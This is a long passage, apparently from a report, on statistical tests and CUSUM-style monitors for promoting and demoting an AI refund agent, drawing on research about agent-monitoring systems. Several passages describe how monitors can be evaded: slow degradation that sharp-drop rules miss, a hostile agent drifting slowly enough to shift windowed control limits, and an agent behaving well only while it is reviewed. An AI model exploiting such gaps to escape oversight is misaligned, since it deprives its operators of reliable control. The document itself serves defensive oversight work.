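Baas and colleagues computed such bets for a trial of at most 50 patients, with response rates of 10% and 24.2%. The Kelly bets did worse than a standard design that stops early, while the deadline-aware bets matched or beat it. The limit on false positives would still hold if the trial departed from its plan.

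*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) describes a test that bases early decisions on a prediction of what an ordinary fixed-size test would conclude at the end. In one simulation, the fixed test had 90% power, the predictive test 91% and a standard e-process 44%. The predictive test needed a maximum sample only about 2% larger than the fixed test's, while existing anytime-valid methods often need nearly twice as many observations. These results suggest that much of the usual loss of efficiency comes from not using a deadline that the operator already knows.

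Another way to use leftover alpha is to randomize the final look. Ramdas and Manole (2023), in *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities*, prove that its threshold can be drawn at random between 0 and 1/alpha. An agent that ends with a wealth of 10 would then have a 50% chance of promotion. Despite the proof, a risk committee would probably find this hard to defend.

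### Confidence sequences

An operator may want to see a range for the agent's error rate as well as a decision. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at one sample size chosen in advance. If the shop recalculates it after every refund, it will sooner or later exclude the true rate. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each refund, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains the difference by where the phrase "for all sample sizes" appears, which is inside the probability statement for a confidence sequence and outside it for ordinary intervals.

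Howard, Ramdas and colleagues developed confidence sequences that work for many kinds of data and whose intervals eventually shrink to a single value, in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018). Waudby-Smith and Ramdas build confidence sequences from bets in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). A separate gambler bets against each possible error rate, and the interval contains every rate whose gambler has not yet multiplied their starting money by 1/alpha. The method works for any score between 0 and 1, so a reviewer could count a refund that is slightly too small as a fifth of an error.

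If every gambler expects a 1% error rate, the upper limit is just under 5% after 73 clean refunds and 3.0% after 150. These limits are higher than the 4.0% and 2.0% from an ordinary one-sided interval because they stay valid even when someone checks the results every day.

The shop could use the same interval for both promotion and demotion. It would promote the agent when the upper limit falls below the intolerable rate of 5%, and demote it when the lower limit rises above the good rate of 1%. If each limit has its own 5% error allowance, the interval has 90% confidence. An interval from 2% to 4% would meet both conditions, because it excludes both the good rate and the intolerable rate. The shop needs a rule for this case in advance, and leaving the agent at its current level seems simplest.

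Deciding from a confidence interval can be less sensitive than using a test designed for the question. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated a treatment with a negligible benefit and tried to show that the benefit was too small to be useful. An e-process designed to show this succeeded in 53.5% of trials, and a confidence sequence succeeded in 14.2%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the e-process allowed a 10% error rate and the confidence sequence used 95% confidence.

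A more basic problem for demotion is that the interval uses the agent's whole history. Suppose an agent handles 500 refunds with a 1% error rate and then deteriorates to 5%. A gambler betting against "this agent is fit" has lost almost everything by the time the agent deteriorates, and must win it back before their wealth can reach 20. That takes nearly 400 more refunds on average, compared with about 90 for an agent that was poor from the start. A CUSUM monitor avoids this delay by limiting how much good history can count in the agent's favour.

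### Stopping a single run

Researchers have already used e-processes to decide whether to stop an AI agent partway through a single task. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026; first version December 2025) starts from a verifier, a model that scores each step of an agent's work. Low scores suggest that the run will end in a wrong answer, and the researchers wanted to know how low the scores must be to justify stopping.

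Even when a verifier is well calibrated, stopping the runs it rates as unlikely to succeed can stop many that would have succeeded. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example in which 99% of runs have a 0.5% chance of success, the other 1% have a 50% chance, and the verifier reports these chances correctly. A rule that stops every run with a chance of 1% or less would stop about half of the runs that would have succeeded.

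*E-valuator* instead tests the null hypothesis that the run will succeed. After each step, it estimates how many times more likely the scores so far are in failing runs than in successful ones. If that ratio were known exactly, it would be an e-process, and stopping the run when the ratio reached 1/alpha would keep the probability of a false alarm at or below alpha, however long the run lasted.

In practice, the software has to estimate the ratio from past runs whose outcomes are known, so the guarantee from Ville's inequality no longer holds. Sadhuka and colleagues set aside some of the past runs, record the highest value the estimated ratio reached in each successful one, and choose a threshold that few of those values exceed. With high probability, the false-alarm rate then stays within the target, provided that new runs resemble the old ones.

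This procedure needs a minimum number of successful runs, given by the same formula as for a clean run of actions. With the researchers' settings and a 5% false-alarm limit, setting the threshold alone takes at least 116 successful runs. With fewer, the monitor never raises an alarm.

The team tested the method on six sets of mathematics and question-answering tasks with three agents. On HotpotQA, which asks questions that require several facts, they allowed a false-alarm rate of 40%:

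| Method | Failing runs caught | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| *E-valuator* | 78% | 31% |
| Estimated ratio with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 84% | 41% |
| Verifier score with a calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |
| Raw verifier score | 84% | 60% |

The method in the second row, which uses the lottery at the final step, slightly exceeded its limit here and also failed on three of the other datasets, which supports the decision to calibrate. On the MATH dataset of competition problems, early stopping preserved 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the text it would otherwise have generated. Accuracy fell almost as much as the amount of text, so the method is probably most useful for catching failures.

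Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, doubt that the added complexity is worthwhile. Their monitor raises an alarm when the verifier's score first falls below a single threshold calibrated on past runs. They compared it with *E-valuator* on mathematics problems and harmful conversations. The simple monitor caught about as many failures overall and raised its alarms earlier, roughly halfway through a wrong mathematical solution. It did best on one of the two sets of harmful conversations, while *E-valuator* with a calibrated threshold did best on the other. The version of *E-valuator* that relied on Ville's inequality exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% with one of the two mathematics models.

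The speed comparison isn't entirely fair to *E-valuator*, because it averages only over the failures each monitor caught. A monitor that also catches hard cases late in a run will look slower. Sadhuka and colleagues also found a simple calibrated threshold much less effective than Schirmer and colleagues did, and the quality of the verifier may explain part of the difference. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced a specialised verifier with the model's own confidence in its words, the share of failures caught fell from over 90% to around 50% at a false-alarm limit of 30%. An operator would probably gain more from a better verifier than from a more elaborate test.

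Neither monitor can decide an agent's permission level, because each uses the steps of one run to check whether that run is going wrong, while a promotion test uses the outcomes of many runs to assess how often they go wrong. Alpha in *E-valuator* also limits a different mistake than it does in a promotion test, namely stopping a good run. A 5% alpha would therefore interrupt up to 50 of every 1,000 successful refunds and would not limit the number of bad refunds that go through.

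A monitor can still change what an agent is fit to do alone. Suppose a shop's monitor worked as well on refunds as *E-valuator* did on HotpotQA, and the shop sent every flagged refund to a person. An agent with a 5% error rate would get about 1.7% of its unflagged refunds wrong, but staff would have to handle a third of all refunds. The shop could reasonably test the agent and monitor together for promotion, counting errors only among the refunds that go out without review. That test would need a new record, because the agent's earlier wealth came from bets on a different error rate.

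## CUSUM monitors for revoking permissions

After promotion, an agent's performance may decline without warning, for example because the supplier updated the model or customers started placing orders that the agent handles badly. The operator has to detect the decline from the agent's record without knowing when it began.

A plain running total is slow to detect a rise in the error rate because, as with a confidence sequence, past correct work offsets new errors. Suppose the shop keeps the promotion test's score with the signs reversed, so that an error adds 1.609 and a correct refund subtracts 0.0412. After 5,000 checked refunds at a 1% error rate, the total is near −124. If the rate then rises to 5%, the total takes about 3,000 more refunds to return to zero, and about 150 of those will be wrong.

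### A total that restarts at zero

If the shop knew that the agent got worse from refund k onward, it could add up only the scores from that point. Since it doesn't know k, it can try every starting point and keep the largest sum. This sum is the statistic of the cumulative sum monitor, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection.

The search over starting points turns out to be unnecessary. As Wang and Xie (2022) explain in their tutorial *Sequential change-point detection*, each new observation changes all the existing sums by the same amount, so the largest one stays the largest. The only exception is when it falls below zero. An empty sum, which starts after the latest refund, is then better. The whole calculation therefore reduces to one rule:

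new score = max(0, old score + 1.609) after an error

new score = max(0, old score − 0.0412) after a correct refund.

The shop demotes the agent when the score reaches a threshold. An agent with a 1% error rate spends about 60% of its time at zero. A single error raises the score from zero to 1.609, and 40 correct refunds return it to zero. The score never goes below zero, so even a long run of correct refunds made while it is at zero doesn't offset later errors.

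With a threshold of 6.9, the monitor raises an alarm at the fifth error within 32 consecutive checked refunds, the sixth within 72, the seventh within 112 or the eighth within 152. The window grows by 40 refunds with each further error, as in the promotion test. A staff member could run the monitor from a list of error dates.

### Average run length and detection delay

The average run length is the mean number of checked actions before a false alarm if the agent never gets worse. The detection delay is the number of actions between when the agent gets worse and when the alarm goes off. A higher threshold lengthens both, so the operator gets fewer false demotions but more errors get through before the alarm.

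Wang and Xie show that a threshold of b guarantees an average run length of at least e^b. They split the score's path into attempts, each starting at zero and ending when the score reaches the threshold or would drop below zero and has to restart. If the agent is still at the good rate, each attempt has at most a 1 in e^b chance of reaching the threshold. The argument is similar to the one that limits the sceptic's winnings in a promotion test. A false alarm therefore takes at least e^b attempts on average, and each attempt uses at least one refund. A threshold of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, guarantees at least 1,000 checked refunds between false alarms on average.

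Once the error rate is 5%, the score rises by an average of 0.0413 per checked refund, as fast as it fell in the promotion test. Dividing the threshold of 6.9 by 0.0413 gives an approximate delay of 167 checked refunds, including about 8 errors. The exact average is 158 for a score that starts at zero. The last error carries the score past the threshold, which lengthens the delay, but resetting the score to zero whenever it would go negative shortens the delay by slightly more.

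In 1971, Gary Lorden proved that no monitor can detect a change much faster than CUSUM when false alarms must be very rare. He measured the worst-case delay over all possible times of the change and all possible histories before it. For a long average run length L, this delay is at least about ln(L)/D for any monitor, where D is the average gain per observation after the change (0.0413 for the shop). CUSUM reaches this limit as L grows. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal on Lorden's measure, meaning that no monitor with at least the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay. Both results assume independent observations and known error rates before and after the change.

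The delay grows much more slowly than the protection against false alarms because it depends on the logarithm of L. Raising the guaranteed run length from 1,000 to 1,000,000 only doubles the approximate delay.

The guarantee of 1,000 is also very conservative when errors are rare. For an agent with independent errors at a rate of exactly 1%, the true average run length at a threshold of 6.9 is about 70,000. A shop that really wanted 1,000 could use a much lower threshold:

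| Threshold | Guaranteed average run length | Exact average run length at 1% | Average delay at 5% | Errors before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 20 | 1,130 | 63 | 3 |
| 5.0 | 148 | 10,400 | 113 | 6 |
| 6.9 | 1,000 | 70,000 | 158 | 8 |

At a threshold of 3.0, two errors within seven refunds are enough to demote the agent. The exact figures are reliable only if errors are independent and a fit agent's error rate is 1%. A fit agent whose errors come in clusters would trigger this monitor much more often.

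Lorden's formula is also inaccurate at such modest run lengths, because it describes the limit as the average run length grows, and the refund example is far from that limit. For an average run length of 70,000, the formula gives a delay of 270 refunds, but the shop's monitor takes 158.

### Large and small deteriorations

The shop designed its monitor to detect a rise to 5%, but the agent may deteriorate by any amount. With the threshold at 6.9, the averages are:

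| Error rate after the change | Checked refunds before the alarm | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no change) | 70,000 | 700 |
| 1.5% | 7,700 | 116 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 40 |
| 2.5% | 840 | 21 |
| 3% | 480 | 14 |
| 5% | 158 | 8 |
| 10% | 58 | 6 |
| 20% | 26 | 5 |

A jump in the error rate to 20% sets off the alarm after about 26 refunds, or roughly five errors, which is the minimum needed to trigger it. The monitor is poor at detecting error rates below about 2.5%, because the score then falls on average and reaches the threshold only when errors happen to cluster. An agent whose error rate has doubled to 2% can pay out about 2,000 checked refunds before the alarm goes off.

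Retuning the monitor wouldn't help much with that case. If the shop scored each refund by comparing 2% with 1%, Lorden's formula would still give a delay of about 1,760 checked refunds for a run length of 1,000. No monitor will catch so small a change quickly, but the shop may not mind, because a 2% agent is in the indifference zone. If several kinds of change are plausible, an operator can run monitors with different target rates side by side, as Wang and Xie mention, but each added monitor brings more false alarms.

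If the shop is unsure about a newly promoted agent, it can also make the monitor more sensitive at the start by setting the initial score halfway to the threshold. An agent that is already at 5% then sets off the alarm after about 97 refunds instead of 158. However, the head start raises a fit agent's chance of an early false alarm by at most about three percentage points.

### When staff check only some actions

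After promotion, people normally stop reviewing every action, and the monitor receives data only from the actions they still check. If staff check a random tenth of the refunds, the delay of 167 checked refunds corresponds to about 1,670 total refunds. About 84 of these are wrong, and staff never check about 76 of the wrong ones. Even if the error rate jumps to 20%, which the monitor detects after only 26 checks, the agent issues about 51 wrong refunds before detection.

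When one refund in ten is checked, the interval between false alarms, counted in refunds, also grows tenfold, so a guaranteed run length of 1,000 checks spans 10,000 refunds. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) handles this case with an "exposure clock" that advances only when someone collects a sample, so the budget for false alarms grows with the number of checks.

An operator that measures false alarms per refund paid can lower the threshold when it audits fewer refunds. At a 10% audit rate, guaranteeing an average of at least 1,000 refunds between false alarms requires only 100 checks between them, or a threshold of ln 100 ≈ 4.6. The delay then falls to about 112 checks, or 1,120 refunds with 56 errors. That is still almost seven times as many errors before the alarm as when the shop audits every refund.

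By choosing an audit rate, an operator therefore chooses how many bad actions to tolerate after a failure. At a 10% audit rate, a shop with 50 refunds a week would check five a week and wait more than seven months, on average, for an alarm. A shop with 5,000 refunds a week would wait only a few days but would issue the same number of wrong refunds in that time.

### Why every CUSUM eventually raises a false alarm

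A fit agent with a constant 1% error rate will eventually make five errors within 32 checked refunds, just as someone who keeps tossing a coin will eventually get 20 heads in a row. Each reset discards the agent's earlier record, so that record can't offset a chance cluster of errors. If the monitor runs for long enough, it is certain to demote a fit agent.

The average run length limits only how often false alarms occur, whereas alpha caps the chance that a false promotion ever happens. A fleet of 100 fit agents, each with an average run length of 10,000 checks, will have roughly one false demotion for every 100 checks that each agent undergoes.

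A monitor can also have a long average run length and still often give a false alarm early. One that gave a false alarm at the first check half the time, and otherwise at check 2,000, would have an average run length of about 1,000. Ramdas proves that e-detectors, a class of monitors that includes CUSUM with its guaranteed threshold, can't behave like this. If the guaranteed average run length is 1,000, the chance of a false alarm within the first t checks is at most t/1,000, so it is at most 10% for the first 100.

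An operator could insist on an alpha-style limit for demotion as well. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, describe how to build such a monitor and how the limit delays detection. The total allowance for false alarms has to cover every day on which the agent might deteriorate, so the share left for later days keeps shrinking. The detection delay therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of the time before the agent deteriorates. An agent that has worked well for three years would get more leeway than one promoted last month, which is a milder form of the problem with the plain running total.

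For permissions, the average run length is usually the better choice, because a monitor shouldn't get slower at detecting problems the longer it runs. A false demotion takes up reviewers' time, but the agent can regain its level by passing another promotion test.

### Control limits and moving windows

Control charts, which Walter Shewhart introduced in the 1920s, are a simpler alternative to CUSUM. They compare each new sample with fixed limits. For example, a shop could count the errors in each batch of 50 checked refunds and demote the agent if there are four or more. An agent with a 1% error rate would set off a false alarm about once in 31,000 refunds. An agent whose error rate rose to 5% at the start of a batch would be demoted after about 209 refunds on average. The CUSUM with a threshold of 6.9 is better on both measures, averaging 70,000 refunds between false alarms and 158 before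 demotion. It can also respond to a disastrous change before the batch is complete.

The batch rule counts errors in each batch separately, so three errors in one batch and three in the next don't trigger it, although together they are strong evidence of a problem. A moving window, such as the last 50 actions that AWS scores, avoids the arbitrary boundaries between batches but still discards everything older. For one well-studied kind of monitor, Wang and Xie give a minimum window length equal to the logarithm of the run length, divided by D. For the shop's figures that is again about 167 checked refunds, so a window of 50 is too short for a change from 1% to 5%, though it would be long enough for a change to 20%.

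Windows cause more trouble when the operator uses them to define normal behaviour. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated groups of language-model agents that learn from one another. Limits based on a fixed early period flagged ordinary learning, while limits based on recent behaviour shifted with an agent that turned hostile slowly enough to avoid detection. The shop can avoid this problem because it chose its 1% baseline as a standard, so the agent's recent work doesn't change it.

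### E-detectors

The exact run lengths above hold only if errors are independent and occur at a constant rate. Shin and colleagues remove both assumptions by extending the betting argument behind anytime-valid tests.

Suppose a new sceptic arrives before each checked refund with £1 and bets that the agent is no longer fit. The sceptics bet like the second gambler in the promotion test, so an error multiplies everyone's money by 5 and a correct refund multiplies it by 0.96. No sceptic can expect to profit while the chance of an error is at most 1% at every step. Under that condition, the sceptics' expected total after t refunds is at most the £t they brought. If the shop stops at a moment that depends on the data, their expected total in pounds is still at most the average number of refunds checked by then. So if the shop stops when the total reaches £1,000, it will have checked at least 1,000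 refunds on average.

An e-detector is any running score that obeys this inequality. Two examples are the total wealth of all the sceptics, which is the Shiryaev–Roberts monitor from the 1960s, and the wealth of the richest sceptic, which is a form of CUSUM. The logarithm of the richest sceptic's wealth equals the usual CUSUM score whenever that score is above zero.

At the same threshold, Shiryaev–Roberts never alarms later than CUSUM, because it tracks the sceptics' total money and CUSUM tracks only the richest sceptic's. After a long run of correct refunds, the sceptics hold a total of about £24, since newcomers keep replacing what earlier ones lost. Three errors in a row then raise the total above £3,000, but the richest sceptic needs five in a row to pass £1,000. With a threshold of £1,000, the Shiryaev–Roberts monitor's average run length for a 1% agent is between 1,000 and about 5,000,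 much closer to the guarantee than CUSUM's 70,000.

That gap comes from the thresholds, and it would mostly disappear if the shop calculated an exact threshold for each monitor. Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts when nobody can calculate one, for example because a fit agent's error rate varies below 1%. They illustrate the point with eight seasons of scores from the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, which fit no simple model. Their e-detector detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned.

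These methods still need a known baseline. The shop has one because a reviewer can mark each refund right or wrong, but many agents produce text that can't be marked this way. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) replace the known baseline with a set of examples collected while the system was working normally. Before each new item, the monitor selects a way the data may have shifted, then compares the item with the examples to test for that shift. It can change its selection any number of times, as long as it never uses the stored examples to make it.

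The guarantee on false alarms is approximate and improves as the set of examples grows, but 30 examples were enough for effective control in the experiments. On three real streams of text and images, including data from an AI scribe in clinical use, the monitors that kept revising their guesses detected shifts faster than fixed monitors with the same run length. An alarm from such a monitor means that the data have changed, not necessarily for the worse. It is therefore a good reason to check more of the agent's work but a weak reason to demote the agent automatically.

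### A rule that notices only sharp drops

A rule can also demote an agent quickly by reacting to a sudden fall in its score. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, a November 2026 simulation by Shihab, Felde and colleagues, examines a rule that demotes agents only after such falls. The rule combines an agent's trust, stability and risk into a readiness score and assigns one of six levels of authority. An agent needs three consecutive scores clearly above the edge of its current band to gain a level. It loses authority at once if its score falls by more than 0.10 in a single interval.

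The researchers ran the rule on 100 simulated histories, each with a deterioration that began at interval 40 and a recovery that began at interval 60. They then spread the same deterioration over 5, 10 or 20 intervals and counted how long the agent held more authority than its current score justified:

| How the score fell | Rule that demotes on sharp drops | Rule that needs three readings in either direction |
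|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.8 of 20 intervals | 9.8 |
| Over 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| Over 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| Over 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 |

The sharp-drop rule almost never acted when the decline was gradual. It lowered the agent's level in 4 of the 100 histories with a five-interval decline and in none with a slower decline. The figure is lower for the slowest decline only because the score took longer to fall below the level the agent already held.

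The result follows from the rule's logic, as Shihab and colleagues point out. If authority can fall only after a sharp drop, a slow enough decline never reduces it, however far it goes. The simulation involved no real agent, and its levels carried no actual permissions, so we can infer little from the durations about any particular deployment. But the flaw would affect any scheme that demotes only on a sudden change, including one that compares this week with last week.

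A CUSUM compares the record with a fixed standard, so a slow decline can delay the alarm but not prevent it. Suppose the refund agent's error rate rises steadily from 1% to 5% over 1,000 checked refunds. The score starts to climb, on average, at refund 375, when the rate passes 2.5%. A rough calculation that ignores chance clusters of errors puts the alarm, and the agent's demotion, near refund 830, after about 22 errors.

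Shihab and colleagues suggest combining an immediate response to sharp drops with a fallback based on the level of the score, though they haven't tested the combination. For the shop, the fallback could be a CUSUM, and the immediate response could cover single events serious enough to act on without waiting for a pattern, such as a refund to a known fraudster.

### CUSUM on language-model streams

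*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that operators should treat deployed language models like industrial processes, with change-point alarms that can trigger human review or suspend a feature. The experiments so far support only part of this, because most of them track words or steps within a single run or conversation. They test change-point detection more than its use for permissions.

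Accumulating evidence across steps helps most when a failure has time to develop. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) collected 2,823 agent runs and trained monitors on only the healthy ones. One monitor predicted each step's telemetry and used a CUSUM to accumulate how unexpected the actual telemetry was. Another used much less compute and judged each step separately. The CUSUM monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when a run had at most three steps left after the failure began, and 40 points higher when it had nine or more. Every monitor that measured how unexpected individual steps were missed gradual drift away from the agent's goal, because each step looked normal given the one before.

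What goes into the sum matters at least as much as the summing. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) measured how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model produces between the start of a fabricated passage and the alarm. All the monitors had an average run length of 100 tokens. Among the passages they caught, the delays were:

| Monitor | Average delay in tokens |
|---|---|
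| CUSUM with a wrong statistical model of the data | 41 |
| Simple classifier that judges each token separately | 31 |
| More flexible classifier that judges each token separately | 18 |
| Neural network that acts as a CUSUM with a learned score | 11–13 |

A CUSUM that added up the wrong quantity was slower than a simple classifier with no memory. Itkin attributes most of the learned monitor's advantage to a better score for each token, and only about a quarter to accumulation. Every monitor missed more than two thirds of the passages. When Itkin included those misses, the delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. Lorden's formula gives a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens, but it describes very long run lengths and the run length here was only 100, so the size of the gap between the monitors' delays and the minimum is uncertain.

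Thresholds may not carry over from one model to another. Dubey calibrated a monitor on one open model, qwen2.5:7b, and used it unchanged on another, llama3.1:8b, with the same tasks and tools. On the second model, the monitor gave false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and ranked a failing run above a healthy one only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Recalibrating it on the second model raised the ranking figure to 89%, so the poor ranking came from using the first model's baseline for normal behaviour, not from the difficulty of the tasks.

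*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) reports a similar problem in 100-turn dialogues about budgets, stock and schedules, where the questions became harder partway through. Şenol used GPT-4o-mini to develop a CUSUM rule for answer accuracy, then applied it unchanged to two other models, where it detected 6 of 18 changes in one and 1 of 18 in the other. A later version reacted sooner and, with thresholds set on GPT-4o-mini, gave no false alarms in that model's 12 unchanging dialogues, but 3 in 12 with Llama-3 70B. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, so the evidence for a transfer problem is weaker here than in Dubey's experiment.

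The refund monitor is less exposed to this risk because a wrong refund means the same thing whichever model issued it, and the 1% standard isn't based on any model's past behaviour. An operator who monitors word choice, response time or a model's own confidence should expect to recalibrate the monitor after every planned model update.

Şenol's simulations also show that a short record reliably reveals only large drops in accuracy. When accuracy started at 80%, one 100-turn dialogue gave an 80% chance of timely detection only if accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points. Pooling six dialogues turn by turn reduced the drop detectable at that rate to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10. On real dialogues from the two other models, a CUSUM on groups of six detected all three kinds of scheduled change, with one false alarm among four groups that had no change.

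Pooling suits a shop that runs many copies of the same agent, since an update that harms one copy probably harms them all. The shop could feed every copy's checked refunds into one CUSUM and reach 167 checks much sooner. But pooling would be a poor way to catch a single copy with a broken tool, because correct refunds from the healthy copies would dilute that copy's errors.

Where software can verify an action exactly, doing so may help more than any refinement of the monitor. Dubey compared the statistical monitor with simple checks that recomputed an agent's stated total from the tool results it had received. The checks caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms in 11 of the 63. A shop that could recompute every refund from the order and the returns policy would audit 100% of them for arithmetic mistakes, and its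 CUSUM for those mistakes would update after every refund instead of every tenth.

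## What the record of an agent's actions measures

The tests for promotion and demotion treat the record as a list of refunds correctly marked right or wrong. But people choose which refunds enter the record, and they miss some of the errors. Several errors may also share one cause. Any of these problems can make an unfit agent look fit, and a longer record may not help.

### Counting proposals instead of payments

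If the shop counts errors only among the refunds that its staff approved, it is measuring the agent and the reviewer together. If an agent gets 20% of refunds wrong and a reviewer stops nine in ten of those, then out of 1,000 proposals the shop pays 800 correct refunds and 20 wrong ones, an error rate of 2.4%. The SPRT would promote this agent about half the time, even though its error rate without the reviewer would be 20%. Counting every approval as a correct action and leaving out rejections is even worse, because it gives every agent a perfect record.

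The simplest remedy is to count the agent's first proposal in every case and record it as an error if it is rejected. If a reviewer changes £40 to £45, or sends the refund back with a hint, the shop ends up paying the right amount, but the agent's first proposal was still wrong. The shop also needs a rule for rejections that aren't errors, such as when the customer has just phoned to cancel the return.

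A subtler bias remains. When a reviewer corrects the agent's reading of a policy on the first refund of a case, the agent also handles later refunds in that case better, but nobody will make that correction after the agent is promoted.

### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the agent decides what it would do but does not act, while a person handles the same case without seeing the agent's decision. The shop then compares the two decisions. The person can't approve a bad decision out of habit, and the agent gets no corrections while it works.

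Disagreements aren't always the agent's fault, though. If staff get 2% of refunds wrong and the agent gets 1% wrong, they will disagree on about 3%. Blaming the agent for all of these would put an acceptable agent's measured error rate in the middle of the indifference zone. A third party therefore has to settle the disagreements, about 30 in every 1,000 cases. Even then, the comparison misses errors that both sides make, such as when both misread the same ambiguous policy.

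Shadow operation also saves no labour, since a person still does all the work. It suits single decisions like refunds better than long exchanges, because the agent doesn't send its emails and so never has to deal with customers' replies.

### Random audits and weighting

After promotion, staff usually check only some of the agent's actions. If they select refunds to audit at random, with equal probability, the audited refunds are a fair sample and the usual tests apply, although a monitor takes longer to detect a decline in the agent's performance. If staff use their own judgment to select refunds, they may overstate the error rate by picking suspicious ones or understate it by picking easy ones.

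A shop may reasonably want to audit large refunds more often. It can correct for this with inverse-probability weighting, which divides each error found by the chance that the refund would be audited. An error in a refund that had a 5% chance of being audited counts as 20 errors, because for each one found, on average 19 similar errors go unchecked. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) describes this as the standard correction when inspection is selective but its probabilities are known and logged.

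Here is how it works for 1,000 refunds:

| | Large refunds | Small refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Number paid | 200 | 800 |
| Number wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Chance of an audit | 50% | 5% |
| Expected audits | 100 | 40 |
| Expected errors found | 10 | 0.4 |
| Weight per error | 2 | 20 |
| Expected weighted errors | 20 | 8 |

The raw error rate among audited refunds is 10.4 out of 140, or 7.4%. The weighted total is 28 errors in 1,000 refunds, which matches the true rate of 2.8%.

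The weighted estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one month. About two thirds of the time, the auditors find none of the eight wrong small refunds, and finding one raises the estimate by two percentage points. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) warns of this large variance at low audit probabilities and reduces it by using predictions about the unaudited cases. Its correction stays valid even if the audit probabilities depend on the whole earlier record. The shop could therefore audit a product line more heavily after an error, provided it sets and logs each probability before checking the refund.

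Weighted errors also work in betting tests, but the sceptic has to bet cautiously because one error may count as 20. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) limits the stakes using the largest loss possible at each audit. Weighting makes the sample fair but doesn't replace the evidence lost by reviewing fewer refunds. With a uniform 5% audit rate, a refund with no recorded error can raise the sceptic's wealth by at most 0.25%, compared with 5.3% if staff review every refund.

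Weighting cannot correct for actions that had no chance of being audited. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of internal agent activity a week, or one to two in every thousand. People review about 50 of the flagged transcripts. These reviews may catch serious problems, but estimating how many errors the monitors miss would require reviewing a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

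Good behaviour under review also need not continue after promotion if an agent can tell the two apart.

### What a missed error does to the test

Suppose staff review every refund but overlook 30% of the wrong ones. An agent with a true error rate of 5% then appears to have a rate of 3.5%, which is inside the indifference zone. The SPRT's calculations are still correct, but they now apply to the recorded errors:

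| Share of errors the reviewer misses | Recorded rate of a 5% agent | Chance that the SPRT promotes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 8% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 21% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 49% |
| 60% | 2.0% | 67% |

The other tests have the same weakness. When 30% of errors are missed, the rule that allows three errors in 153 refunds promotes an agent with a true error rate of 5% about 21% of the time. The betting test eventually promotes it about 26% of the time.

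If the shop knows the miss rate, it can test the rates the reviewer would record, 0.7% and 3.5%. An agent with a flawless record is then promoted after 102 refunds instead of 71, and an agent at the good rate needs about 44% more reviews on average. If the shop is unsure of the miss rate, it should assume a high one, since overestimating it makes false promotions less likely.

Reviewers can also reject correct refunds. If this reviewer wrongly rejects 1% of them, an agent with a true error rate of 1% appears to have a rate of about 1.7%. The chance that the original test fails to promote this agent then rises from 6% to 22%. The problem is worse when errors are rare, because nearly all of the agent's refunds are then correct ones that the reviewer could wrongly reject.

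### How often reviewers miss errors

A 30% miss rate may be optimistic. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. The instructions warned that the automatic checks covered only basic functionality, and some of the defects passed them. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the failures for which a rating was available.

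The participants weren't professional refund reviewers, and some of the defects were hard to find. The share fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a single miss rate can obscure large differences between tasks. Attention also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This difference is based on few cases, though it remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

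A better display may not solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the interface people use to check a web-browsing agent's work. The 12 participants in the final study found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

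Asking for more reviews can make each one less careful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that the safest policy sends only some actions to a person, because each request uses up some of that person's attention. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval.

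An agent also seems to improve when its reviewer gets tired and misses more errors. If the agent's true error rate stays at 5% while the reviewer's miss rate rises from 10% to 60%, the recorded error rate falls from 4.5% to 2%. Weber and Taneja's promotion rule, which requires human corrections to fall over time, could then promote an agent that has not improved.

### Measuring reviewers with seeded errors

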